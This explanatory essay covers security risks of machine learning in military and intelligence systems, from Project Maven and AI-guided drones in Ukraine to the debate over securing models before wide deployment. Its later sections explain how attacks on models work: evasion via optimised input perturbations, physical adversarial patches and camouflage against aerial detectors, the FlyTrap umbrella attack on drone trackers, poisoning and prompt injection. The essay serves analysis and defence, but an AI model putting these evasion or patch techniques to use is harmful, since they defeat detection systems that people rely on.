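# Security risks of machine learning in military and intelligence systems, and the problem of securing it after deployment

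## How do militaries and intelligence agencies use machine learning, and what could an attacker gain?

Machine learning produces software by having a computer derive rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use it to search drone and satellite imagery, sift intelligence, steer unmanned vehicles and process paperwork. It also has its own security weaknesses, which may let an opponent fool a system, tamper with what it learns or extract secrets from it without breaking into the military network it runs on. Engineers often cannot patch these weaknesses as they would ordinary software, and since 2019 several authors have argued that governments must address them before the systems become too widespread to fix.

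Most of the public evidence comes from the US, and much of the rest comes from the war in Ukraine. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the US Congress's audit agency. This number is only a rough guide to how much the department uses machine learning. Each specific scenario in which the department employs AI is one use, so a small office tool and a targeting system could each count once. The department's definition of AI is also broader than machine learning, because it covers any machine doing work that normally takes human intelligence.

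### From a drone camera to a commander's decision

A machine learning system is built around a model, which uses numerical settings called parameters to turn inputs into outputs. A model can have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions, according to *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers. Training sets these parameters. In the usual method for image recognition, people collect pictures and label each one with the right answer. A program then compares the model's output with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes a description of a tank, for example; the model learns whatever patterns the data contain. Lohn points out that it can't distinguish useful patterns from accidental ones. If most of the tank photographs show snow, the model may learn to treat snow as evidence of a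 tank.

A trained model can score only the categories it was trained on. When Lohn ran a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown University landmark, through a common image classifier, it labeled the building "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence, followed by "palace" and "monastery" in the low single digits. The classifier had no category for universities, so "castle" was a good guess, but it was wrong, and the confidence score did not indicate the error.

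Project Maven, which the Department of Defense started in 2017, is the best-documented military case. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, and operators searched it frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment (Al-Monitor, 2026). *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022) describes a modest original plan in which a model would make the first pass over footage that three-person teams had been working through, and analysts would then confirm what it highlighted. The training data included at least 4 million images of military objects such as warships, all labelled by people (Wikipedia, *Project Maven*).

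Suppose a drone films a truck on a road. A computer-vision model scans the frame, gives the truck's shape a high score as a military vehicle, and marks it. The user sees a yellow box around it in Maven Smart System, the project's main software platform, which the data company Palantir builds. Blue boxes show friendly forces and off-limits places. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the next steps. An analyst checks the label. The software shows the detection on a map with all its other data on the area, which came from 179 sources in 2024 for the US command responsible for the Middle East. Someone selects the truck as a target, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result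 through the same sensors.

The vision model's output feeds the next step in this chain, so other sensors and people have a chance to catch its mistakes. But the commander who approves the strike sees a box, a map symbol and a ranked list rather than the original imagery, and how well the analyst can check the output depends on how much time and independent information they have.

### Other uses

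Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, do less clearly defined tasks. Anthropic's Claude has supplied the language functions of Maven Smart System on classified networks. Sean Batir was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US intelligence agency for imagery and maps. CSIS cites his account that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, draw up courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision models. The truck on the road might therefore be reported to a commander as part of a sentence about a supply convoy. Palantir also offers tools for building agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can take actions as well as write.

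Machine learning also steers vehicles. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, killing three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the station and that onboard software chose the target for the last stretch of the flight. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building to reach them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation.

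Office work is probably the largest use by number of users. In June 2026, about 1.5 million of the Department of Defense's roughly 3.5 million personnel were using commercial AI tools (Fortune, 2026). In Maven Smart System, a language model helps staff look up the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Logistics is less advanced. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department was not yet good at connecting its supply-chain data from procurement onwards (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

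### Where the model runs

A hosted model runs on central servers that users reach over a network, while an edge model runs on a device in the field, such as a drone or vehicle.

Claude on a classified network runs on servers that users reach through a connection. The Department of Defense's cybersecurity guide for AI, DoD (2025), covers hosting on the department's own hardware, in a commercial cloud or in a mixture of the two. In each case the surrounding servers and software act as a "security wrapper", which supplies computing power, monitors for intrusions and helps the system recover. Guards and locked doors protect the machines, and an engineer can update the model for every user by replacing it on the server. The weak point is the connection, because a unit that loses it can no longer use the model.

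The Russian drones reflect the opposite trade-off. Ukrainian experts examined the wreckage of several and found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for remote control. Without a radio link, a drone has no signal for the enemy to jam. But it carries its model into enemy territory, where it may well come down intact, and any improvement to the model has to be installed on each drone separately. Some systems will fall in between. James Mazol, a senior research official at the Department of Defense, told the conference Harper covered that the department wants secure computing both in its priority theatres and at the edge.

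### What security protects

Security specialists classify attacks by which property they damage: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (outputs stay correct) or availability (the system keeps working). Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies these categories to machine learning models, where an attacker may want to learn about the training data, cause wrong output, or disrupt timely access.

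The Russian drones have already had a confidentiality failure. The Insider reports that researchers opened a recovered module and found unencrypted data, including images of the terrain and code listing the categories of object the system was meant to recognise and attack. A defender with that list knows what to hide or disguise. A hosted model trained on classified material can also leak information, without any hardware being captured, if an outsider can query it enough times.

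Lohn illustrates an attack on integrity with a hypothetical logistics model that orders supplies based on past demand. An adversary alters the records so that, whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the model sends only half the usual amount of tank oil to Syria the next month. Anyone who can arrange a large order of screws can then leave tanks in Syria short of oil. The software keeps running and nothing in it looks broken, because it is applying a pattern it found in its data.

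A system's availability matters more as the staff working with it shrinks. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than two thousand, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS. An opponent who shut the system down for a day, or just slowed it, would leave those 20 people to do work that previously took more than two thousand.

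### Vulnerability, threat and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use to harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat is somebody with the means and the will to do it. Risk depends on both of these and on the consequence of a successful attack, and a common shorthand multiplies the three:

risk = (chance that someone attacks) × (chance that the attack works) × (harm if it does)

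A badly flawed model may therefore carry very little risk. Lohn gives the example of a film recommendation service, whose model can be manipulated, though few people have a reason to do so. Good design can also lower the risk without removing the flaw. A sticker on a stop sign can make a car's vision model read the sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. But the car may well stop anyway if it also has radar and lasers, and its software is programmed to treat a stop sign as likely at a junction.

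Multiplying the three terms is a simplification, because attackers look for systems that are both weak and important, so the terms tend to rise together. Nobody has published reliable values for any of them in a military system. The formula is more useful for finding out where people disagree. Lohn holds that every machine learning model is open to some kind of attack. If that is right, a dispute over whether to field one is largely about who would attack it, what else in the system would stop them, and what would happen if the attack succeeded.

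### Why the military case is different

A lack of known attacks in peacetime is weaker evidence of security for a targeting system than for a bank's fraud filter. A fraudster wants money soon and moves on when a target becomes hard to exploit. A foreign intelligence service can study one system for years, and if it finds a weakness, it has good reason to save it for a war.

Armies also lose equipment to their enemies. Many attacks become easier with an exact copy of the model to practise on, and Lohn compares having one to recovering a crashed spy drone and using it to design camouflage against others of its type. In December 2026 a Russian engineer, Dmitry Kuzyakin, claimed that a Russian team had done something close to this with Ukraine's Hornet strike drone. He said the team had opened up the drone's "brain" and run it in simulated flight, where it found and destroyed imaginary targets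 until the team understood how it worked. His account appeared in Russian state media without technical evidence (Mironov, 2026, *Russian engineers hacked the brain of the Ukrainian drone "Hornet"*), so it is one side's wartime claim. The method is still sound in principle, because an enemy can run a captured model in a simulator and test disguises against it for as long as it likes.

The data are often secret, which makes a model harder to build and defend. The Department of Defense cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, Mazol said. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a scheme under which up to 12 British defence firms may train models on Ukrainian battlefield data inside a protected platform that the data never leave. The trained models could still expose some of the data, since a model can retain traces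 of its training examples.

Errors by military machine learning systems can kill people whether or not an enemy causes them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that harm to civilians rose, and it found no evidence that the technology had reduced that harm. The rise does not prove that Maven caused the deaths, and the finding is about performance, not sabotage. It still matters for security, because where investigators struggle to establish what part a model played in an ordinary error, they would also struggle to recognise an error that an enemy had planted.

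Finally, many units depend on the same system. Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users by September 2026, by Mazol's count, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A flaw in a shared model reaches all of its users at once, and they have fewer separate tools for checking a strange result. If the model is hosted, a repair also reaches them all. Maven draws on many data feeds and more than one model, so a single flaw would not necessarily affect the whole system. Its language functions were more exposed. In 2026 the department fell out with Anthropic over contract terms and ordered its contractors to remove Claude. Undersecretary Emil Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch to a substitute, so availability was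 in doubt even without an enemy attack.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

News reports about "AI attacks" mix attacks that use AI with attacks on AI systems. An example of the first is a criminal who has a language model write malicious code and then uses it against an ordinary network. An example of the second is a soldier who paints a truck so that a vision model overlooks it. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), treats securing the components of AI systems, thwarting AI-enabled attacks, and using AI for cyber defence as three separate tasks. One operation can involve both kinds of attack. Kuzyakin's team, for example, says it used neural networks to break into the Hornet. The argument for securing military machine learning early concerns attacks on AI systems, whether or not the attacker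 uses AI.

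## What is the argument for securing these systems before they spread?

The early-security argument is that armed forces must secure machine learning before its adoption makes later repair too expensive or too slow. Jason Matheny made the financial case at an intelligence conference in September 2019. He had run IARPA, the research funding agency of the US intelligence community, and had recently founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank that later published Lohn's primer. C4ISRNET's *The 3 major security threats to AI* (2019) reports that he compared AI with ordinary computer systems, where engineers were still adding protection against weaknesses dating from the 1980s or earlier. He said that unless developers built security into AI from the start, the alternative in some cases was to "spend billions of dollars retrofitting security years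 from now".

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Trained models have weaknesses that ordinary computer security does not remove.
2. Capable adversaries will look for those weaknesses and use them.
3. Repair gets more expensive and slower as more units carry a model and more people and systems depend on it.
4. Armed forces are adopting machine learning quickly.
5. Therefore security has to come before wide adoption.

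The conclusion follows only if engineers already know enough about the weaknesses for early work to help, and if delaying the systems for this work is less of a burden than the later repairs and attacks it would prevent. Supporters of the argument rarely state these assumptions.

### The support for each premise

Ordinary security keeps intruders out of a network and corrects programmers' mistakes. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter's August 2019 report for Harvard's Belfer Center, explains why that isn't enough. Even if careful people train a model on clean data and nobody breaks into their computers, an attacker can still fool it by changing its input. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) mentions an experiment in which researchers rotated a revolver in a scene and a vision system mistook it for a mousetrap. This premise has the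 firmest support of the four, and the technical reasons for it come later.

The evidence that adversaries will exploit these weaknesses is more indirect. The attacks take little effort, at least in a laboratory. Lohn produced many versions of an attack on an image classifier in one afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second. But he had an exact copy of the model, and a laboratory attack is little guide to how often people attack real systems. In an undated article that CSET republished, Lohn said he believed real attackers had already used such methods, based on his conversations with engineers at AI companies, who answered with "more of a nod and a wink". Neal Ziring, technical director of the National Security Agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in the same article that research on detecting attacks was far less mature than research on performing them.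 A shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence either way. The premise rests mostly on adversaries' motives and on the long record of states exploiting other kinds of software.

The user numbers for Maven Smart System and commercial AI tools leave little doubt that these systems are spreading. It is less clear whether security work has kept pace. Matheny said that less than one percent of AI research and development funding went to AI security, but that figure dates from 2019, and C4ISRNET gives no source for it.

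Repair could become harder over time for two reasons. First, there are more copies to fix, and an army with 1,000 drones may have to recall and test all of them. Second, users come to depend on the system. When a small targeting staff relies on Maven Smart System to do the work of a much larger one, switching it off for a week of repairs is a serious problem even if the update costs almost nothing. Comiter adds a form of dependence that users can't see. Military datasets are expensive to collect, so projects share them, and an enemy who tampers with one dataset may compromise every model that engineers later train on it.

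### Three versions of the argument

Comiter wants the government to buy AI only from companies that meet a set of "AI Security Compliance" requirements, much as businesses that handle card payments must meet the card industry's security rules. He proposed that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Department of Defense's central AI office, run the scheme for the military. Projects could apply for a waiver if an attack would have no effect on them.

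The scheme starts with a "suitability test", which covers how much value the system adds, how easily an adversary could attack it, what damage would follow, what would be lost by going without it, and whether something other than AI could do the job. The result can be full autonomy, use under human supervision, or no AI at all. Comiter's example is a model that identifies enemy aircraft from their radar signatures. A country could guard its training data perfectly and still be exposed, because the enemy owns the aircraft and can record the same signatures, train its own model, and practise attacks on it. If such a system is too easy to attack, the right decision may be not to build it.

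Comiter is frank about the drawbacks. Publishing data and models helps outsiders check them for bias, but it also helps attackers. Companies will complain of the burden or insist that their product is not high-risk, and detailed rules are hard to write because the technology changes quickly. He is less careful with history. After listing the harms done through social networks and connected infrastructure, he concedes that better planning might not have prevented them, then calls it "certain" that prevention would have been easier than cure. He does not compare the costs to support this.

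Waltzman and Szayna, both at the RAND Corporation, wrote in November 2019 for a national commission on AI of which Matheny was a member. They open with a scenario in which a tank brigade's vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, and its crews shoot at their own side. They say this is based on a real incident, though the tanks involved had no such system. Their main complaint is that the team that ran Project Maven had no explicit instruction to work out how an enemy might deceive its models, and they want every later programme to have one. They also ask for enforceable standards where public safety is at stake, and for confidential ways to report flaws.

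Waltzman and Szayna base their proposal on the emergency response teams of the early internet. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the network. Within weeks Carnegie Mellon University had a coordination centre for computer emergencies, and other organisations set up similar teams. A second worm a year later showed that the new teams were not coordinating with each other, which led in 1990 to an international forum that had more than 400 members by 2019. They would extend this network to machine learning and hire people with new skills, because an attacker can deceive a model without the unauthorised access that such teams normally look for.

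This is an odd precedent for acting early, because people set up the response teams after the damage. The teams also did not solve the problem. Waltzman and Szayna themselves quote a US Navy review from March 2019, three decades after the worm, which found the country "too often incapable of defending itself". Their proposal may be better read as a hedge that would build security into new programmes now and have people ready to respond when it fails.

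Lohn, writing in December 2020, is the least inclined to set a general rule. He rejects a ban on machine learning and wants policymakers to compare risks and benefits case by case. He told the interviewer in the CSET article that the aim was to make sure people understood "the whole package of what they're asking for", not to stop deployment. He also expects defenders to be losing for some time. New defences tend to fail soon after publication, and retraining a model costs more than finding another way to attack it.

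That last point weakens the argument for securing systems early. If a defence lasts a year and a drone takes three years to reach the troops, money spent on making its model harder to fool may be wasted before the drone first flies. Lohn therefore puts more trust in safeguards around the model, such as additional sensors, redundant components and people who can intervene, which don't go out of date when somebody publishes a new attack.

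None of the three texts claims that a model can be made free of weaknesses, so armies that waited for such a model would wait indefinitely. In practice, securing these systems first means deciding where a vulnerable model is acceptable, protecting its data, and designing the rest of the system to survive its mistakes. Comiter would also apply his suitability tests to systems already in use, and take the worst systems offline until their operators had updated them. He and Lohn disagree more sharply about developing attacks on other countries' military AI. Comiter sees advantages in it, partly because the practice would help the US harden its own systems. Lohn thinks the disadvantages often outweigh the benefits, since the US is among the countries with most to lose if such attacks become normal.

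### A worked example

The argument for securing these systems before they spread depends on a few quantities. The figures here, all invented, show how.

An army plans to field 1,000 drones that carry the same vision model. Securing the design before production costs $10 million, plus whatever the army loses by getting its drones later. Call this cost of delay D. Alternatively, the army fields the drones now and retrofits them later at $0.2 million each. Until the retrofit is complete there is a 5 percent chance that an enemy exploits the weakness and does $1 billion of harm, an average loss of $50 million. For simplicity, suppose that early security prevents this loss entirely. In millions of dollars:

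cost of securing first = 10 + D

cost of waiting = (0.2 × 1,000) + (5% × 1,000) = 200 + 50 = 250

For 1,000 drones, securing them first is cheaper unless the delay costs more than $240 million. For N drones, the threshold is 0.2N + 40 million dollars, so it rises by $200,000 with every drone the army buys.

The calculation changes for a hosted model, because the cost of correcting it doesn't depend on the number of users. Suppose engineers can retrain, test and install a corrected model for all 1,000 users at once for $5 million. The cost of waiting to secure the model then falls to $55 million, and securing it first saves money only if delaying deployment costs less than $45 million.

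| Invented case | Cost of waiting | Securing first is cheaper if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drones, each needing its own retrofit | $250m | $240m |
| 100 drones, each needing its own retrofit | $70m | $60m |
| One central update for all users | $55m | $45m |
| One central update, quick enough to cut the chance of a successful attack to 1% | $15m | $5m |
| One central update, with a 5% chance of attack and $100m of disruption while the system is offline | $155m | $145m |

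The argument is much stronger for edge models than for hosted ones. But the last row shows that dependence can make it strong for hosted models too. Updating the model is no harder than before, but users have organised their work around the system and can't easily do without it.

Even in the central-update case, $50 million of the $55 million is the expected loss from attack, and no later update can recover it. That average also understates how much the loss matters to a government. An insurer with thousands of similar policies can treat a 5 percent chance of losing $1 billion as a $50 million loss, but a country that might lose the opening battle of its only war could reasonably pay far more to avoid that risk. D, the cost of delay, can likewise understate the harm of waiting. If troops die because a useful drone arrived a year late, that harm is not really a sum of money, which is one reason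 armed forces adopt machine learning before it is secure.

### Does late repair really cost more?

People who argue for early security often cite a rule of thumb from software engineering that a mistake costs many times more to fix late in a project than early. The reasoning is plausible, since one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with tests and manuals based on it. But when Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the rule to its sources in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, they found weaker evidence than its popularity suggests.

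Nearly every citation led back to a 1981 textbook by the software engineer Barry Boehm and his related work. The textbook used data from a few large companies in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. Its curve for large projects rose about a hundredfold before the software reached the customer. One later paper listed nine studies of the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's book used data from real projects. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

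They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had timed their work and recorded the stages at which each defect entered the product and was removed. Older defects mostly didn't take far longer to fix, as they should have if the rule held. The median design error took 11 minutes to fix at the design review, 13 minutes in system testing and 14 minutes in acceptance testing with users. Requirements errors went from 13 minutes to 24 in system testing, but the times varied so much that the difference could have been chance. The only statistically clear increase was for errors from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes at the first review and 24 when they survived until the testing of individual components. That threefold increase is far smaller than the 37 to 250 times reported in the older literature.

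This is good evidence against a universal law, but the records end before delivery, so they contain no repairs to software in use, which are the ones that matter here. The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All followed the same disciplined development method, which came from the institute that employed two of the four authors. Menzies and colleagues accept that the effect may persist in systems that are complex or need high assurance, which include many weapons.

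Evidence from larger systems is mixed. Menzies and colleagues cite a 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel that found the cost of patching software in the field rose exponentially compared with fixing it during system testing. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early in development, though nobody can check the underlying data. On a missile defence system with a million lines of code, however, design changes took only about twice the effort of changes made during coding and testing. Boehm credited this to the developers' having dealt with the riskiest parts of the architecture early. If he was right, early work can keep the cost of later changes from rising steeply, so a flat cost curve is not a reason to skip that work.

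The study also counted only the minutes that developers spent finding a fault, correcting it and checking the correction, which is a narrower measure than the early-security argument needs. A military retrofit includes that work, but most of its cost may come from getting the change onto every device and having the authorities approve it again. In the invented example, the $200 million comes entirely from multiplying a modest cost by 1,000, not from assuming that an old flaw is harder to understand than a new one. So the premise can hold without the rule of thumb, but only for systems where those distribution costs are real, and anyone who relies on the premise ought to estimate them instead of quoting a ratio of 100 to 1.

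Menzies and colleagues contrast an aircraft carrier's basic design, which is expensive to change after a bad early decision, with the software for its lifts or radar displays, which can change often as long as the connections between the parts are well defined. A drone's trained model may be more like that software, if the drone has a safe way to accept a new one. The decisions to include a safe way to update the model and a second sensor to check the first are more like the carrier's basic design, because they are expensive to change later.

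### Collingridge's dilemma

Early action has a problem of its own, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). In his example, a government could easily have changed the design of cars in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution they would cause. Once the pollution was obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

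The argument for early security relies on the second half of this dilemma and tends to leave out the first. A compliance checklist from 2019 would have dealt mainly with doctored images, poisoned training data and stolen models. It would probably have omitted prompt injection, in which a language model follows text in a document it reads as if that text were an instruction. Researchers named the attack only in 2022, and by 2026 military targeting software used language models.

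To account for this in the worked example, suppose there is an even chance that the early work guards against the wrong weakness, so the army still bears the cost of the retrofit and the expected attack loss. Securing the 1,000 drones first then costs 10 + D + 125, and the acceptable cost of delay drops from $240 million to $115 million. For the central update, it drops from $45 million to $17.5 million. Ignorance weakens the case for securing first in both examples, but a large delay cost would still be acceptable for the drones.

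The usual reply is that some controls help whatever the flaw turns out to be, and Collingridge's own advice supplies the basis for it. He doubted that anyone could predict a technology's effects well, so he advised people to prepare for being wrong. His suggestions, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping several options open, choosing systems whose performance suffers little from a mistake, and keeping the cost of correction low. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his test, under which a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and if the mistake's costs are small and easy to remove.

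Much of what the three founding texts recommend passes this test. Comiter wants operators to keep maps of which systems share a dataset or model, so that when one is compromised they know at once which others to check. Waltzman and Szayna ask for a manual override and for continuous testing of any system that keeps learning in use. The redundant components Lohn recommends would limit the damage from a fooled model however the enemy fooled it. Keeping a second supplier available also passes, since a list of cyberattacks would not have included the contract dispute over Claude.

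Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that the ignorance about future problems that makes it attractive also makes it impossible to price. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars. A developer can't spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, and Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much is enough. Croy adds that a less flexible design can be the reasonable choice when time is short, and cites the race to the moon as one example. General-purpose controls can also create risks. If engineers can update a drone in flight over a radio link, an enemy could jam the link or break into it.

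Croy answers that knowledge comes by degrees. The consequences of electric cars were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of petrol cars had been in 1908. The risks of some kinds of machine learning are likewise better understood than those of others. Researchers have been fooling image classifiers for more than a decade, so an army buying a drone that recognises vehicles can ask for protection against specific, well-documented attacks. It knows much less about what can go wrong with a language-model agent, so it has to rely more on the general controls, and a slower rollout is easier to defend.

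One way to learn more about a system is to start with a small number. If the army in the example fields 100 drones and waits before building the other 900, retrofitting the first batch costs at most $20 million, and the rest can have a better design. But an enemy with a good attack may save it until all 1,000 are in service. The army would learn little about deception from a year without incident with its first 100 drones unless a red team (a friendly group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) was also trying to fool them.

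## How can an adversary deceive, corrupt or spy on a model?

A red team or an enemy can interfere with a model while it learns, when it receives an input, or when it returns an answer. The attacks differ a good deal in what the attacker must know beforehand and in how much evidence there is that they work outside a laboratory.

| Attack | What the attacker does | What the attacker needs | Property at risk |
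|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Changes an input to the finished model | Control over what reaches the sensor, and preferably a copy of a similar model | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or process | A route into the data, perhaps years ahead | Integrity |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in text that a language model will read | A way to put text in front of the model | Integrity, and confidentiality if the model can send data out |
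| Model extraction | Builds a copy from the model's answers | Many inputs with their outputs | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Tests whether a given example was in the training data | The example and the model's confidence scores | Confidentiality |
| Model inversion | Reconstructs what the model has learned about a category | The model itself, or its answers | Confidentiality |

### Evasion as a search problem

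An evasion attack changes the input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. The attacker takes an input x with the correct answer y and looks for the small change d that makes the model's error as large as possible:

maximise error(model(x + d), y), with no pixel changing by more than e

The limit e keeps the change hard to notice. Training uses nearly the same calculation, but it adjusts the parameters instead of the picture, and does so to reduce the error instead of increasing it.

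A linear model makes it easy to see why small changes can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "tank". The weights average 0.01 in size, and some are positive and others negative. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score slightly, and together they lower it by

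10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

Few people would notice a shift of 0.02, which is about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. But if the model converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, as is usual, the shift lowers its estimated probability that a picture with an original score of +1 shows a tank from 73 percent to 27 percent.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing, because it would raise the score about as often as it lowered it. Its net effect would typically be around 0.02, a hundredth of the attacker's. So a model can pass every test with randomly noisy pictures and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. The attacker's effect also grows with the number of pixels. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, it would be only 0.02. Lohn gives this as part of the reason image models are so exposed, since every pixel is another value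 the attacker can adjust.

A neural network isn't linear, so it doesn't give each pixel a fixed weight. An attacker with a copy of the network can still calculate how small changes to each pixel would affect the score, alter the picture slightly, and repeat. Lohn did this to the photograph of Healy Hall, which the classifier had labelled "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. After the attack, it labelled the building "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence, though the two pictures look the same to a person. A rule that sends only low-confidence results to an analyst would not have caught the error.

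The attack is harder without a copy of the model, especially if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer. Lohn expects the doctored photograph to fool many other classifiers too, although they would be less likely to label it "triceratops". An army hiding a tank can use this kind of attack because any label other than "tank" will do. But to make a plywood decoy pass for a missile launcher, an army needs the model to give one specific wrong label, so it has to know more about the enemy's model.

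### From altered pixels to painted vehicles

An enemy usually has to change the vehicle a drone is filming, or the vehicle's surroundings, because it rarely controls the pixels inside the drone's camera. Any pattern it adds must still work after printing, in sunlight and from a moving viewpoint.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared putting such a pattern on a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof with putting it on strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car. When they added the patterns to overhead images by computer, the strips cut the detector's average confidence that a car was present by 85.5 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the roof sheet.

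Outdoors the order reversed, and the roof sheet worked better than the strips. Woo and Lee credit these results to an earlier field test by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. Viewed from about 40 metres above a side street, the roof sheet reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. The strips reduced it to 43 percent in one test and 75 percent in another. Woo and Lee suggest that the sheet did better because it moves with the car and stays in view, whereas the strips depend on careful placement and the right background.

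Over a car park, at about 60 metres, the roof sheet reduced confidence to 21 percent of normal in shade, but only to 51 and 75 percent in two tests in sunlight. On the side street, the results in sun and shade were more similar.

Woo and Lee only simulated weather, by adding fog, rain, snow and changes of brightness to the images. The roof sheet's effect on confidence fell from 72.6 to 64.1 percent. But the simulated weather also reduced the detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score) from 56 to 34 percent when there was no pattern. Losing some protection in fog may therefore matter little to a vehicle crew if the drone can hardly find vehicles anyway. Woo and Lee also conclude that designing patterns with simulated weather in mind doesn't help, but their figures are less clear, because the patterns designed that way reduced confidence by less and precision by more.

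In one of the study's control tests, a random pattern on the roof, designed against no model, cut precision from 56 to 20 percent. The optimised sheet cut it to 6 percent, so a good part of the benefit came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar. This complicates results across the field. The study also tested only one detector design, from 2018, and the attackers had full access to it. A lower confidence score hides a car only if it falls below the operator's threshold for reporting one.

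How well a camouflage pattern on a vehicle fools a detector depends partly on the viewing angle. In simulations for *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), patterns that covered a vehicle's body worked better when the camera looked down from a higher angle. The tyres, which the pattern didn't cover and which help a detector recognise a vehicle, were then mostly out of view. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) simulated cameras 5 to 40 metres away and found that older patterns did worst in a level view of the vehicle's side, where more of the unpatterned surface shows.

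The same researchers designed a pattern against four detectors at once, printed it on film and wrapped it around a 1:18 scale model car. It pushed detectors' confidence below 50 percent in 66 to 73 percent of cases, about 10 percentage points less often than in simulation. The pattern did no worse against detectors they had not used to design it, so an enemy may not need the exact model if it has several similar ones. However, a scale model test differs greatly from viewing a muddy tank from a kilometre up. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents a method for hiding people with patterned clothing, describes such camouflage as "highly challenging", particularly under drone reconnaissance, where angles and light keep changing.

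### Attacking a whole machine

The best demonstration against real products is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), an attack on small drones that follow a person automatically. Such a drone stays at a constant distance by keeping the box that its tracking model draws around the person the same size in the picture. The team printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the model draw a smaller box. The drone's software treats a smaller box as a sign that the person is moving away, so the drone flies closer.

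The team tested this on three commercial drones, flying each ten times, without copies of the drones' models. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights and within 6 metres in three, but never came close enough to hit. Two lighter drones, which normally follow at about 2 metres, came within half a metre, one in six flights and the other in eight. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern looks rather like a standing person. When the team designed the attack using copies of two tracking models, it pulled a drone to within half a metre in every trial, though for safety an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand. The attack worked well at up to 20 metres, and the team thinks it could extend to 30 or 40.

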